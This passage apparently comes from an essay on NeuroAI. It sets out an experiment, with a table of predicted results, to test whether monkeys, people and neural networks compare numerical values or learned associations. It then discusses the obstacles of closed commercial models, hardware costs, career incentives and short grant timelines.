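The two sets differ in which pairs appear during practice. In set A, the symbol for 3 mostly appears with 5 or 6, so it is the larger only 20 per cent of the time. The symbol for 4 mostly appears with 1 or 2, so it is the larger 80 per cent of the time. In set B these percentages are reversed. The practice trials are all accurate, but none shows that 4 is larger than 3, which the subjects can know only from the dots. Finally, researchers test 3 against 4 in both sets without saying which answer is right.

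| Measurement | If subjects compare values | If subjects compare associations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 3 against 4 | Equally common in both sets | Rare in set A; most answers wrong in set B |
| Activity just before an error | The signal for value is unusual | The signal for "usually larger" is unusual |
| Give 3 the value signal of 5 | Subject picks 3 | No change |
| Give 3 the association signal of 5 | No change | Subject becomes more likely to pick 3 |
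| Remove the value signal | Subject fails at comparing and at matching symbols to dots | Subject fails only at matching |
| Practise again with the percentages swapped | No change | Answers follow the new percentages |

Researchers can make the last change in all three kinds of subject. In the networks, they can also replace or remove a signal exactly. In the monkeys, they could briefly silence the cells that carry the value signal, on one side of the brain and then on both. Replacing the signal for 3 with the signal for 5 would be much harder there, because cells that prefer different numbers may lie close together.

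More errors in set B would not be enough to rule out the value explanation, because someone who compares values could also slightly prefer symbols that are usually the larger, and would then make more mistakes in that set. Researchers should reject the value explanation for a system only if removing the value signal ruins matching but leaves comparison intact. The failure at matching would confirm that the intervention had worked.

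Researchers should reject the association explanation if changing the association signal has no effect on the answers and errors are equally common in both sets, in a sample large enough to detect a modest difference. For people, the evidence would have to come from errors and retraining, so the conclusion would be weaker. If changing each signal changes the answers, neither explanation is complete.

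Each subject learns both sets, so researchers can compare a monkey's results on one set with its results on the other. This matters with only two monkeys, because the mice in the motor-cortex experiments differed so much from one another. The networks would need controls with random weights, and the researchers would have to choose their analysis before seeing the results. The monkeys might compare values while the networks compare associations. In that case, the mechanism found in one would not apply to the other, even if both made the same number of errors.

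### Slow animals, closed models and short contracts

The networks in this study might take a few days to train, while the monkeys might take many months. A project like Stanford's lasts five years, during which AI companies will replace their models several times. A finding about one commercial model could be out of date before the matching animal experiment is finished. Researchers can best guard against this by studying open models, which they can store and examine again later, and by checking each new model for the same mechanism. If the mechanism doesn't carry over from one release to the next, an experiment lasting years is probably a bad way to study it.

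The next difficulty is that outsiders can usually send questions to a commercial model but can't read or change its activations. They could run the behavioural part of the number study on it, but not the swaps needed to decide between the explanations. Anthropic's researchers could look for a workspace inside Claude, but outsiders who wanted to repeat the interventions had to use open models. A company could run outsiders' experiments on its own computers and return the results without releasing the weights, though it would then control which experiments took place.

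Open models solve only part of the problem, because large ones need expensive hardware. Fellous and colleagues report that academics can't compete with industry for staff or equipment. Students and postdocs at their workshop suggested that companies could pass older computers on to universities, which would be enough to study small networks.

Career incentives may be harder to change. Fellous and colleagues say that productive NeuroAI research needs teams, but doctoral training often pairs one student with one supervisor. They also attribute the shortage of multi-laboratory projects to a lack of incentives and funding. A student who spends three years collecting monkey data for a joint study may publish nothing until the end, while a colleague who works on open language models could publish several papers in that time.

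Short grants often make this worse. IVADO announced its call in September 2026 and requires projects to finish by the end of March 2027, which is long enough to build a simulated dataset but too short for most animal experiments. A joint programme could start with work that fits this schedule, such as behavioural tests and small networks, and train animals only if the two explanations still make different predictions. Funders could also help by paying for shared data and failed replications, and universities by counting them when hiring.
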